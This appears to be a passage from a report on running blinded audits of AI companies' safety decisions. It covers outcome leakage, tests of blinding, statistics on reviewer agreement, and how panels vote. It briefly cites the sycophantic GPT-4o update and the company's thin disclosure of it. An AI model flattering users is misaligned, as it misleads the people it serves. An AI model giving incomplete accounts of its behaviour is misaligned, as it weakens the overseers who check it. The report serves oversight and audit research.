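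Even a report that met every STREAM criterion would not contain everything the file needs. STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers. It applies to a single document and judges the quality of the reporting, so a company can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It also lets companies leave out hazardous details if they give them to an independent body, and the auditor would then have to request them from that body.

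Companies also publish these reports alongside the release, so the writers usually know what the company has decided and are explaining why. The auditor has to remove the conclusions before showing the results to a blinded panel, but the writers chose the remaining results to support those conclusions. The internal test logs and earlier drafts would show what they left out.

STREAM would have supplied nothing for the GPT-4o update, because sycophancy is outside its scope and OpenAI reserved system cards for bigger launches. The company admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. A similar standard for model behaviour could have helped, because the last item in the list would have required OpenAI to report the testers' doubts on the day of the launch. An auditor would then have had an account of those doubts written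 by someone who did not yet know they were justified.

### When a reconstruction fits too well

Sometimes the records are too incomplete to show how people decided, and the auditor has to infer it from the decisions themselves. Dunn and Beltran face this problem in drug discovery. For decades, chemists set aside molecules that looked dangerous without testing them, so the data used to train today's safety models contain few of them. Generative AI now proposes similar molecules. To find out where the data are sparse, a company has to reconstruct which molecules its chemists would have rejected.

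If the chemists followed a written rule about chemical structure, the company needs only its text and the dates it applied. If they used their judgement, Dunn and Beltran propose training a classifier, a program that sorts molecules into "rejected" and "kept", on past decisions for which records survive. The classifier may use only the information the chemists had. The company should also record the thresholds they applied, any cases where someone overrode the rule, and how often the chemists agreed with one another.

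That last figure can help check for leaked information. Dunn and Beltran warn that where the chemists often disagreed, a very accurate reconstruction is "potential evidence of leakage rather than fidelity". The program may have matched their decisions so well because it had information they lacked, such as a later test result. The paper proposes a method and reports no new data, so nobody yet knows how often the check would catch a real leak.

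Suppose that for every molecule, 80% of qualified chemists would make one choice and 20% the other. Two chemists then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A program with the same information does best by always predicting the majority's choice, which matches an individual chemist's decisions in 80% of cases. In general, if two decision-makers agree in a proportion A of cases, the most accurate reconstruction possible is right in a proportion (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2. A program that matches 95% of the decisions when A is 68% has probably learned something from outside the file, but another explanation has to be ruled out first: if one chemist with consistent habits made all the decisions, the program may have learned those habits.

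An auditor can apply the same check to a panel. Suppose reviewers working separately agree with one another on 68% of files, but the panel's majority matches the company's original decision on all 20. If the company's staff decided much as the reviewers do, the chance of a match would be about 0.8 on each file and only about 1% on all 20. The auditor should then suspect that reviewers can tell from the files what the company decided. With only five files, such as Anthropic's five judgements on novel weapons, a perfect match would happen about a third of the time and would show very little.

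Even when a file matches the decision suspiciously well, every document in it may be dated before the formal approval. A draft announcement, or a memo written to justify a choice the leaders had already made, can predate that approval by days. A search by date will miss such papers, so the compiler has to look for them separately.

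## Keeping reviewers from learning the outcome

Reviewers can still learn the outcome from the news or from colleagues, even if every late document is removed from the file. Leakage is any route by which reviewers learn or guess the outcome, or the original decision, other than by reasoning from the evidence. It was a minor problem in the New Zealand birth study, because midwives were unlikely to recognise a stranger's labour from an hour of heart-rate trace. But someone qualified to judge an AI release has probably used the model, and may know somebody who tested it.

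### Routes of leakage and the cost of closing them

| Route | Countermeasure | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Prefer little-reported decisions; recruit where the story got less attention | Reviewers may not know the company's market or legal duties |
| A small expert community | Exclude former staff and outside testers; recruit from neighbouring fields | The audit loses people who understand the tests best |
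| Model names and dates | Use code names, and "day 12" instead of a date | Reviewers can't tell what rival models could already do |
| The fact that someone chose the case | Mix in decisions that turned out well, and tell reviewers so | Failures are still far more common in the pile than in real life |
| The file's length and tone | Use one template, one page limit and a blind compiler | Reviewers can't see how much evidence staff had, or how worried they sounded |

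Dates are harder to remove than names because reviewers may need them to judge a decision. For example, whether it was reckless to release a model that finds software flaws depends partly on what freely available models could already do that month. The compiler can leave out the date and instead list how the strongest of those models scored on the same tests. A specialist could still work out the month from the scores, but is less likely to do so by accident.

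Capability levels are the hardest detail to mask. Anyone who follows Anthropic's system cards might recognise the feasibility scores and time savings from the exercise on Mythos 5.2. Fewer people would recognise the model if the compiler replaced the numbers with "low feasibility" and "large time saving", but the compiler would then be doing part of the panel's judging. The scores should therefore stay in, and the auditor should expect some reviewers to recognise the model.

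Reviewers who know that an auditor picked a particular decision will suspect that it went badly. Spokane Journal of Business' *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* describes a study that avoided this. Researchers took scans from a settled malpractice case and mixed them with others chosen to resemble a normal emergency caseload. They paid 31 radiologists $100 each to read the set, without mentioning the lawsuit or how any patient had fared. Expert witnesses had said that the original radiologist missed three spinal injuries, and all 31 readers failed to find the same two of these. The readers weren't careless, since 30 of them correctly read a similar case that had never gone to court. An auditor can hide a suspicious account among other accounts in the same way, but a controversial model release is harder to hide because there are far fewer routine releases than routine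 accounts.

A failure also tends to have a longer file. After an attack on a hospital, lawyers and engineers look for every message that mentioned the risk, while nobody searches the records of a release that went well. If failures come with 300 pages and successes with 80, reviewers will soon notice the pattern. The compiler should search the records of every decision using the same terms and time limit.

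### The Mayfield fingerprint

Forensic laboratories face a related problem when an examiner checking a colleague's work already knows the colleague's conclusion. In March 2004, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The print came from a bag of detonators found near the scene of the Madrid train bombings. A retired examiner working on contract verified the match, and the head of the unit then reviewed it. Both knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. The FBI arrested him in May and held him for 14 days, until Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

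An international panel of fingerprint experts concluded that knowing the first examiner's answer had "tainted" the later examinations. The head of the unit admitted his high regard for his two colleagues had biased his own review. But *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General) did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. The verifier had left no notes and declined an interview, and colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's view sway him. The two men's prints were also unusually alike, with as many as ten features in similar positions. A court-appointed expert, who was under no pressure to agree with the FBI, made the same mistake.

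That expert was independent of the FBI but knew its answer. He later recalled when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so his error doesn't show what an examiner who had never heard of that identification would have done. The outside reviews of DeepMind's safety case and of Mythos 5.1 had the same limitation.

The first examiner's markings are better evidence of bias. He charted 15 features that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's. When investigators looked at the bag print alone, they found little or no support for five of them, and Daoud's finger had no such features. Before seeing Mayfield's prints, the examiner had marked seven features for a computer search, and none of the five was among them. Investigators concluded that he had found those five in the blurred print because he had already seen them in Mayfield's clear one. The early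 markings helped show this because Mayfield's prints could not have influenced them.

The FBI also missed a chance to correct the mistake. Spanish police reported in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its answer. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the FBI should have given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to a conclusion, which is close to what a blinded re-adjudication does.

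### Blind verification since then

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes the FBI's later reforms. The laboratory first tried to make decoy cases, so that verifiers could not assume every package contained a match, but found this difficult and slow. It instead used real cases, requiring blind verification whenever an examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print in a case, including when the conclusion was "no match" or "inconclusive". A supervisor chooses a verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier gets an unmarked photograph, because notes or a computer search screen could reveal the first result.

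The examiners told the watchdog that they could not guess the original conclusion from these packages. That is encouraging, but a count of right and wrong guesses would be stronger evidence.

In April 2024, an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's findings, because the second examiner knew those findings beforehand. The psychologist Dror (2025) cites the ruling in *Biased and Biasing* as an example of bias passing from one person to the next through a check that was supposed to be independent.

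It is less clear that blind verification catches more errors. *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), from the US forensic standards body OSAC, notes that nobody has published a complete, well-designed comparison of the costs and benefits of blind and open verification. Wortman's *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (2018) describes a US Army laboratory that verified all its fingerprint comparisons blind for six months and recorded the disagreements and the time spent, but OSAC still lists the question as open.

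There is better evidence that context changes examiners' answers. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements when told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes might have occurred anyway, as the New Zealand clinicians' second readings suggest.

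### Showing the file in stages

Some information can bias a reviewer and still be necessary. A fingerprint examiner, for example, eventually has to see the suspect's print. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure for such cases called linear sequential unmasking. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner studies the print from the crime scene, writes down what it shows and states how confident they are.

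After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner may revise the first analysis within limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or allow additions but no deletions. It could also make the limits depend on the examiner's initial confidence, allowing changes to tentative judgements but forbidding changes to confident ones or requiring a blind review by somebody else.

An AI auditor doesn't need such limits. A laboratory generally has to report one conclusion, but an auditor can publish the answers from every stage side by side.

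A later version of the method covers any kind of information. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet on which analysts rate each item from 1 to 5 for how biasing, objective and relevant to the task it is. The least biasing, most objective and most relevant items come first. In an AI file, test scores would rate highly for objectivity and relevance. The company's name has little relevance and could strongly bias reviewers, so they should see it last or not at all. An executive's memo urging a quick launch is harder to place, because it may show that staff were under pressure but also gives reviewers a clue to what they decided.

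A release file could use these stages, with reviewers recording a verdict and their confidence after each:

1. The rule in force, the test results under a code name, and the scores of other models available at the time.
2. The planned safeguards and the proposed terms of release.
3. Staff members' own interpretations of the results, including any disagreement.
4. The company's name and the date, if reviewers need them to judge whether the company could deliver the safeguards it promised.

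Suppose 70% of reviewers would release the model after the third stage, but only 45% would after learning the company's name. They may have considered something relevant about the company, such as a history of weak safeguards, or they may have remembered a scandal that followed the release. The auditor should ask those who changed their minds why, and treat the third-stage answers as the blinded verdict.

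Someone who knows the whole case has to manage these stages. *Sequential Unmasking*, an earlier proposal for DNA laboratories, gives the job to a case manager, who decides what to test while the analyst works without seeing irrelevant details. In the Army trial, blind verifiers could request relevant facts, such as the kind of surface a print came from. An AI panel needs a similar person to answer its questions, preferably in writing, so that there is a record of any hints in the answers.

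### Hiding who is paying

A reviewer may also lean towards whoever commissioned the review. In American lawsuits, each side hires its own experts, and lawyers can often predict what a particular expert will say. In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed that an intermediary choose the expert, who would give an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it.

The intermediary could pick at random from a list of qualified experts. Robertson explains in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that a litigant who dislikes the opinion may keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. A litigant who uses a blind opinion in court must disclose every other blind opinion obtained on the same question, and so would gain little by asking ten experts and presenting the one who agreed.

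In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested how jurors would respond to such experts. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts, and randomly varied whether one of the experts or neither was described as blinded. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, but only 46% of jurors found negligence when neither expert was blinded. A blinded expert seemed more credible, and doubled the odds of a negligence finding when testifying for the plaintiff or halved them when testifying for the defendant. From 46%, doubling the odds would raise the share finding negligence to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%.

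The experiment measured how persuasive blinded experts are to jurors. It could not show whether those experts are more often right, and jurors would presumably also trust a badly blinded expert if the judge called the expert blinded. A company that advertises a "blinded audit" would gain the same credibility whether or not the blinding had worked, so it should also have to publish a test of the blinding.

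Robertson's intermediary hides who requested the review but not what happened to the patient. An AI audit can hide both, and needs to, because a reviewer who knows that a victim's lawyers commissioned the work can infer that there was a victim. Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong* recommends that lawyers use reviewers who don't know the outcome, partly because an opinion formed without hindsight is easier to defend under cross-examination.

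The right to withhold an unfavourable opinion makes sense in litigation, where nobody would otherwise risk using a blind expert. In an AI audit, it would let a company commission reviews of five releases and publish only the three favourable ones. Publicly registering each audit before it starts would show that the other two existed.

### What masked journal review achieved

Some medical journals have tested hiding authors' names from reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomised trials of this practice. Three trials measured the quality of the reviews, and three measured how often reviewers recommended rejection. Hiding names had no clear effect on either, but results varied widely between trials, and the pooled estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

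One possible explanation is that the masking failed. Some reviewers discovered or guessed who the authors were despite the missing names. The same could easily happen in AI safety, where reviewers may recognize a company from a distinctive test or turn of phrase.

Masking could also have worked without changing the overall rejection rate, if it made reviewers harsher on famous authors and kinder to unknown ones and the two effects cancelled out. Bruce and colleagues point out that the purpose of masking is fairness, which the trials did not measure, and warn against concluding that masking is useless.

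These trials are therefore weak evidence against hiding outcomes. The Dutch doctors saw a perforated appendix as a much clearer clue to the quality of care than an author's name is to the quality of a paper. But the trials do show that auditors can't assume that deleting names blinds the reviewers.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

The simplest test of the blinding is to ask reviewers to guess the outcome, with "unsure" as an option. The auditor should ask after reviewers have locked their verdicts, since the question may prompt them to try to identify the case. One index is the share who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly, which would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly and about 0 if everyone guessed at random. If 12 of 20 reviewers are right, five are wrong and three are unsure, the index is (12 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.35.

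A score of 0.35 suggests that the outcome leaked to reviewers, but it could also be luck. If the 17 reviewers who guessed had each tossed a coin instead, there would have been about a 7% chance that 12 or more were right.

The index can also mislead when the panel reads unequal numbers of failures and successes. Suppose there are six failures and 12 successes, and one reviewer guesses "it went well" every time. That reviewer gets 12 right and six wrong, for an index of 0.33, without knowing anything about any case. The auditor should calculate the index separately for failures and successes and then average the two. This reviewer would score −1 on the failures and 1 on the successes, for an average of 0. The auditor can't make this correction with only one case, so reviewers who assume that every audit concerns a disaster will look well informed whenever it does.

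Even a genuinely high index may be a good sign. A file that describes weak safeguards and a dangerous model should lead a competent reviewer to expect trouble, and a panel that could never predict an outcome from good evidence would not be much use. The auditor therefore needs to know how each reviewer arrived at the guess. The form can offer these answers:

- I recognised the case.
- Somebody told me about it.
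- The way the file was written or arranged gave it away.
- The evidence made this outcome likely.
- I was only guessing.

Only the first three indicate leakage. Suppose six of the 12 reviewers who were right had recognised the case. Of the other 14 reviewers, six were right, five were wrong and three were unsure, which gives an index of (6 − 5) ÷ 14, or 0.07. In that case, the blinding failed for those six and apparently held for the rest.

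Reviewers can be mistaken about their own reasoning, or may not want to admit that they recognised a case. Asking them to name the company and describe what happened would identify those who only thought they recognised it. Their verdicts are worth analysing separately, because believing a false story can bias a reviewer too, as Fischhoff's false reports biased his subjects.

Clues in the presentation need a different test. The auditor can give people outside the panel only the index, headings and page counts of each file, and ask them to guess the outcomes. If they do better than chance, the compiler should rework the files before the real panel sees them, since the guessers had no evidence to reason from. The auditor can also ask someone to spend an hour trying to identify each case with a search engine, because changing the code name won't hide a case that can be found in five minutes.

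### What leakage does to the result

Suppose 60% of truly blind reviewers would release a model, compared with 25% of those who know that it later caused harm. If 30% of the supposedly blind panel recognise the case and judge it as informed reviewers would, the share in favour of release is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 42% + 7.5% = 49.5%.

The panel would therefore narrowly oppose a release that a clear majority of blind reviewers would have approved. Leakage also leads the auditor to underestimate the effect of knowing the outcome. The true difference between blind and informed reviewers is 35 percentage points, but the auditor would observe 49.5 − 25 = 24.5 points. If every reviewer recognised the case, the difference would disappear, and a careless auditor might report that the panel had no outcome bias.

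One remedy is to exclude the reviewers who recognised the case. This works if they would otherwise have judged it like everyone else, but they may be the people who follow the field most closely. Suppose they make up 30% of the panel, and that if every reviewer had been blind, 80% of them and 60% of the whole panel would have approved the release. The other reviewers' approval rate must then be about 51%, since 0.7 × 51.4% + 0.3 × 80% ≈ 60%. The exclusion therefore gives a figure of 51%, which is accurate for the less knowledgeable reviewers but too low for the whole panel.

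Alternatively, the auditor can keep everyone and correct the total. If a share r of the panel recognised the case, the estimate for blind reviewers is

(observed share − r × informed share) ÷ (1 − r).

With the figures above, that is (49.5% − 7.5%) ÷ 0.7 = 60%. The 25% comes from the informed panel, which is another reason to have one. The correction is most useful when the auditor knows roughly how many reviewers recognised the case but not which ones, for instance because reviewers reported anonymously whether they recognised it.

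But the correction depends on an accurate value of r. If 40% recognised the case but only 30% admitted it, the observed share would be 46% and the corrected one 55%, still five points too low. The correction also assumes that people who recognise a case are as biased as people the auditor tells about it. Someone who vaguely remembers a headline may be less affected than someone who has just read a page about the victims.

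Dividing by 1 − r also magnifies chance variation in the observed share. At 30% recognition, the variation grows by 43%, which is tolerable. At 80%, it becomes five times as large, and the corrected figure would mean very little unless the panel were huge.

The auditor should publish the uncorrected share, the share excluding reviewers who recognised the case, and the corrected estimate. If all three lead to the same verdict, leakage probably didn't determine it. If they differ, as they do here, the auditor should say so rather than choose one.

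These methods may not be enough for a case as widely reported as Tumbler Ridge. Almost any Canadian reviewer would recognise the account, and so would most people who work on AI safety. Changing the user's age, country or choice of weapon would disguise the case, but might also change how dangerous the user seemed. The auditor could still use the case to test today's criteria, but shouldn't call the panel blind.

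### Reviewing before the outcome exists

The most reliable way to keep reviewers from learning an outcome is to have them review the decision before the outcome occurs. If a panel had reviewed the ChatGPT account in July 2025, the month after OpenAI decided not to call the police, nobody on it could have known about an attack that was still about seven months away. The auditor would not have needed to disguise any details to hide the outcome, and could have chosen specialists in violent threats without excluding those who follow Canadian news.

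Reviewing a decision before its outcome is known would also help with Chiodo's objection that auditors need access to people as well as documents, because the staff who made the decision couldn't reveal the outcome. They would still reveal what they had decided, so the panel should interview them only after recording a first verdict.

The time a panel has before the outcome is known varies widely. OpenAI was already changing GPT-4o's instructions three days after it began rolling out the April 2025 update, which is too little time for most panels. The company's decision on a release also becomes public on the day it is announced, so a panel that must be blind to the decision too has to work before then. METR's early observations on Mythos 5.2 suggest that there is sometimes time for this.

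The drawback of reviewing decisions before their outcomes are known is that nobody can tell yet which ones will matter. An auditor who waits can review the known failures and a few successes, but one who wants a verdict on every failure before it happens has to review every decision. That may be practical for large releases and threshold judgements, but not for suspicious accounts, where a random sample would probably miss the worst cases.

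Companies may also object that if eight of ten experts advise against a release and the company goes ahead, the experts' answers could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Depositing the answers with a third party would protect them from alteration, but probably not from a court order. If the company reads the answers and cancels the release, it may prevent harm, but the auditor will never find out how the release would have gone. If the answers stay sealed for a year so that they can't influence the release, the company could release a dangerous model without seeing the experts' warning. The auditor should therefore agree beforehand on what level of concern would justify opening them early.

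## How many reviewers are needed and what to do when they disagree

A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can still be wrong, and another expert may reach the opposite verdict from the same file. The auditor therefore needs several reviewers and a way to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have long asked doctors to judge whether medical care harmed a patient.

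### Thirty doctors and the same 319 cases

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) asked 30 American and Canadian doctors to read the same 319 reports on patients who had fared badly after leaving hospital. The doctors rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly the evidence suggested that medical care had caused the problem. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as a vote that the patient had suffered an "adverse event", or harm caused by care.

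All 30 doctors agreed that the care was not at fault in seven cases, but at most 28 agreed that it was at fault in any case. One doctor found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. Years of practice, reviewing experience and attitudes to patient safety did not predict how a doctor would vote, so an auditor could not have used doctors' backgrounds to identify the harsh reviewers.

A common measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

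kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa for all pairs of doctors was 0.26. The doctors called 40% of cases adverse events on average, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. A pair with the same 40% rate and a kappa of 0.26 would agree on about 64%.

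An auditor should publish the raw agreement alongside kappa, because kappa depends on how common each answer is. If two reviewers each call 10% of decisions unsound, they will agree on 82% of decisions by chance. Agreement on 87% then gives a kappa of only 0.28.

The study shows how much experts differ when they all have the same papers and the same knowledge of the outcome. It shows nothing about blinding, because all 30 doctors knew that the patients had done badly.

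### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of real adverse events that the reviewer identifies. Specificity is the share of other cases that the reviewer correctly clears. Researchers would normally calculate both by comparing the votes with the right answers, but nobody had the right answers for these 319 cases. Forster and colleagues instead used latent class analysis, which assumes that each case belongs to one of two hidden groups and looks for the figures that best explain the votes. It works like this:

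1. Guess the share of cases that are real adverse events, and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
2. From those guesses, calculate the probability that each case is a real adverse event, given who voted which way.
3. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers and recalculate the figures in step 1. A reviewer who voted "yes" on most of the probable adverse events now gets a high sensitivity.
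4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The analysis put the share of real adverse events at 46%. The average reviewer had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, but individual sensitivities ranged from 0.06 to 0.93.

On these figures, if 14 of the 30 reviewers voted that an adverse event had occurred, it was more than 99% likely that one had, even though most of the panel voted the other way. If the care had not been at fault, we would expect only about five of the 30 to blame it by mistake.

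The method measures the doctors' accuracy using only their votes, so if most of them had shared a mistaken idea of what counts as harm, it would have scored those doctors as accurate.

Few AI companies make enough decisions for an auditor to repeat the exercise. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found in simulations that estimates could be very unreliable when the condition was rare, the sample was small and not every case had a verified answer. Altered files could help by giving the auditor some cases with known answers. If the auditor has raised the test results in a file far beyond a threshold, the auditor knows that a reviewer who answers "not crossed" has made an error.

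### How much matching votes prove

Suppose k out of n reviewers call a decision unsound. Let p be the share of all decisions that are unsound, s the reviewers' sensitivity and c their specificity. The probability that this decision is unsound is

p sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ [p sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − p)(1 − c)ᵏcⁿ⁻ᵏ].

For three votes out of three, the figures from the hospital study give

0.46 × 0.64³ ÷ (0.46 × 0.64³ + 0.54 × 0.17³) = 98%.

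Nobody knows what share of AI safety decisions are unsound, but it is probably lower than the share of adverse events among patients who had already come to harm. The last column of the table assumes 10%.

| Votes calling the decision unsound | Probability if 46% of decisions are unsound | Probability if 10% are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 76% | 29% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% | 41% |
| 3 of 3 | 98% | 86% |
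| 4 of 4 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 of 9 | 96% | 75% |
| 6 of 9 | over 99% | 96% |

When only 10% of decisions are unsound, a two-to-one vote against the company is more likely to be wrong than right. Even if all three reviewers vote against it, there is a 14% chance that the decision was sound.

Requiring unanimity protects companies from unfair verdicts but misses most bad decisions. Three reviewers who each condemn an unsound decision 64% of the time will all condemn it only 26% of the time (0.64³). Suppose an auditor reviews 100 decisions, ten of them unsound. A unanimous panel of three would catch two or three. A majority of three would catch seven, but would also condemn about seven of the 90 sound decisions. A majority of nine would catch eight and wrongly condemn about one. A panel of nine is therefore much better than a panel of three, if the auditor can get enough of the reviewers' time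 and the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Independence here means that once the auditor knows whether a decision was sound, one reviewer's vote doesn't help predict another's. This independence is unlikely in a small field whose experts may have worked together, read the same papers and relied on the same tests.

Suppose all the reviewers wrongly condemn the same 1% of sound decisions, perhaps because they all trust a misleading test, while each reviewer's overall accuracy stays the same. A decision that all four reviewers condemn is then only 64% likely to be unsound, compared with 96% in the table. If they all wrongly condemn the same 3% of sound decisions, the likelihood falls to 38%.

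A shared blind spot can make unanimous approval worthless as evidence. Suppose one unsound decision in five has a flaw that nobody in the field knows how to spot. If nine reviewers all approve a decision, the formula gives a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that it is unsound. The true chance is about 11%, slightly above the auditor's initial 10%. All nine approve every decision with the hidden flaw, but they unanimously approve only 19% of sound decisions because each reviewer sometimes rejects a sound one by mistake.

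Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine AI models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges are worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. On the main set of questions, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges Kohli added, the total could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

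Choosing judges that look different may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

People may share fewer errors than AI models do, so these figures don't carry over to a human panel. But even a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers' errors would make 12 reviewers equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

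Shared errors also distort the accuracy estimates used in the formula. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The paper recommends a model that allows for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any. A few dozen AI decisions would provide little data for such a model. A simpler precaution is to calculate the result assuming no shared blind spot, repeat the calculation assuming one or two plausible ones, and publish the range.

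### Would a finer scale help?

Reviewers could give a rating instead of a yes or no. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) compared two scales on which doctors judged whether better care could have prevented a death. One had five points, from "definitely" to "definitely not", and the other ran from 0 to 100. The data covered 191 deaths in Britain and 111 in the US.

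The finer scale was no more reliable. On either scale, real differences between the deaths explained about 27% of the variation in British ratings and 22–23% in American ones. The rest came from the reviewers. Consistent differences in their harshness explained only 7–17% of the variation. Most of the variation was inconsistency from one review to the next, so adjusting for each reviewer's harshness would have removed only a small part of the noise.

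Averaging the reviews works better. If one review has a reliability of r, the average of n independent reviews has a reliability of nr ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]. If r is 0.25, five reviews reach 0.63, and it takes 12 to reach 0.8, the level Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a judgement about an individual death.

Noise also makes some cases look more extreme than they are. In the British data, reviewers rated the death as probably or definitely preventable in 9% of individual reviews. After the researchers removed the estimated effect of reviewers' inconsistency, the share of deaths in those categories fell below 1%. An auditor who reports the most alarming of 12 risk estimates would likewise be treating noise as a real extreme.

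Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that reviewers should stop estimating whether a death was preventable and rate the quality of care instead. They see no evidence that a death rated at 40% is twice as preventable as one rated at 20%. This is a good reason not to add up reviewers' probabilities to get an expected number of AI disasters. The probabilities are still useful for comparing blinded and informed reviewers of the same file, because that comparison doesn't require either group's numbers to be accurate.

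### Private votes first, discussion second

Reviewers usually agree more after discussing a case with each other, but their judgments are not necessarily more accurate. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song et al., 2024) summarises three experiments in which several panels discussed the same grant proposals. The panels agreed with one another less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand. A study of hospital care also found that discussion did not improve reliability. If an auditor reports only a panel's consensus, the result may therefore depend on who happened to be on the panel.

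Discussion corrects misreadings. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, raters who classified published studies agreed 45% of the time before talking and 88% afterwards. They corrected mistakes and kept some real disagreements. But because the raters had talked to one another, the increase doesn't show that a second group would have reached the same answers.

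Discussion may also make verdicts harsher. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated the strength of each study separately and then agreed on a rating. The agreed rating matched the lowest individual rating in 21 of 27 cases. The paper suggests that discussion exposes flaws that individuals miss. But Rastogi and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers saw scores from fictitious colleagues. Reviewers who started with a high score lowered it 64% of the time, while those who started with a low score raised it only 24% of the time. The fictitious scores couldn't expose real flaws, so part of the downward shift may come from social influence.

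The most senior reviewer can also sway the result. Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at a 2022 AI conference to discuss papers with or without seeing one another's names. Final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when names were visible (p = 0.04).

Speaking order may also affect decisions. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on US medical device panels, where seating determined who spoke first. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,544 papers at a machine learning conference and found no sign that the first speaker influenced the outcome. The different result may be because these reviewers had all submitted written opinions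 before the discussion began, or because they typed their comments anonymously instead of sitting round a table.

The auditor should collect a private vote from every reviewer, hold an anonymous written discussion, and then collect a second private vote. The first vote is the panel's verdict, and the second shows what discussion changed. The auditor should ask anyone who switched which page or argument changed their mind. Both votes should be published, unlike in the Norwegian birth audit, which reported only the answers reviewers agreed on after discussion.

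### Who should know how each reviewer voted

Reviewers may refuse less when the people they judge can learn their names. Taiwan's national health insurer pays doctors to check a sample of claims and refuse payment for unnecessary treatment. In October 2016, it began a trial in which hospitals and clinics learned who had refused their claims. In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers working under the new rule 1,457 claims that anonymous reviewers had already checked. The anonymous reviewers had refused an item in 33.6% of the claims, and the named reviewers did so in 13.7%.

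Senior doctors who didn't know the reviewers' identities then assessed the reviews of 695 of these claims. Under either rule, they thought about 15% of the decisions were wrong, but the share that were too harsh fell from 11.1% to 2.6% and the share that were too lenient rose from 4.0% to 12.8%.

The new rule also required a second reviewer to agree before the insurer refused payment. Wang and colleagues counted only the first reviewer's answer, but that reviewer may have answered differently knowing that a colleague would check a refusal. The reviewers who signed also came from specialties that had volunteered for the trial. The size of the effect of signing is therefore uncertain, though the insurer's research found that doctors avoided signed reviewing because they feared peer pressure and offending senior colleagues.

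An AI expert who condemns a leading company's decision may fear losing a future job, a grant or early access to models, so the company should not learn how each person voted. But anonymity has drawbacks. When anonymous reviewers in Taiwan made errors, they were usually too harsh, and outsiders can't check an unnamed reviewer for conflicts of interest. The FDA, the US drug regulator, generally rejects secret ballots on its advisory committees because it wants the public to know which expert holds which opinion.

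An auditor can answer part of that objection by publishing the reviewers' names and interests, listing their verdicts under code numbers, and giving a third party the key that matches numbers to names. If the panel has only one virologist, the company might still guess who wrote the comments on viruses.

### Choosing the reviewers

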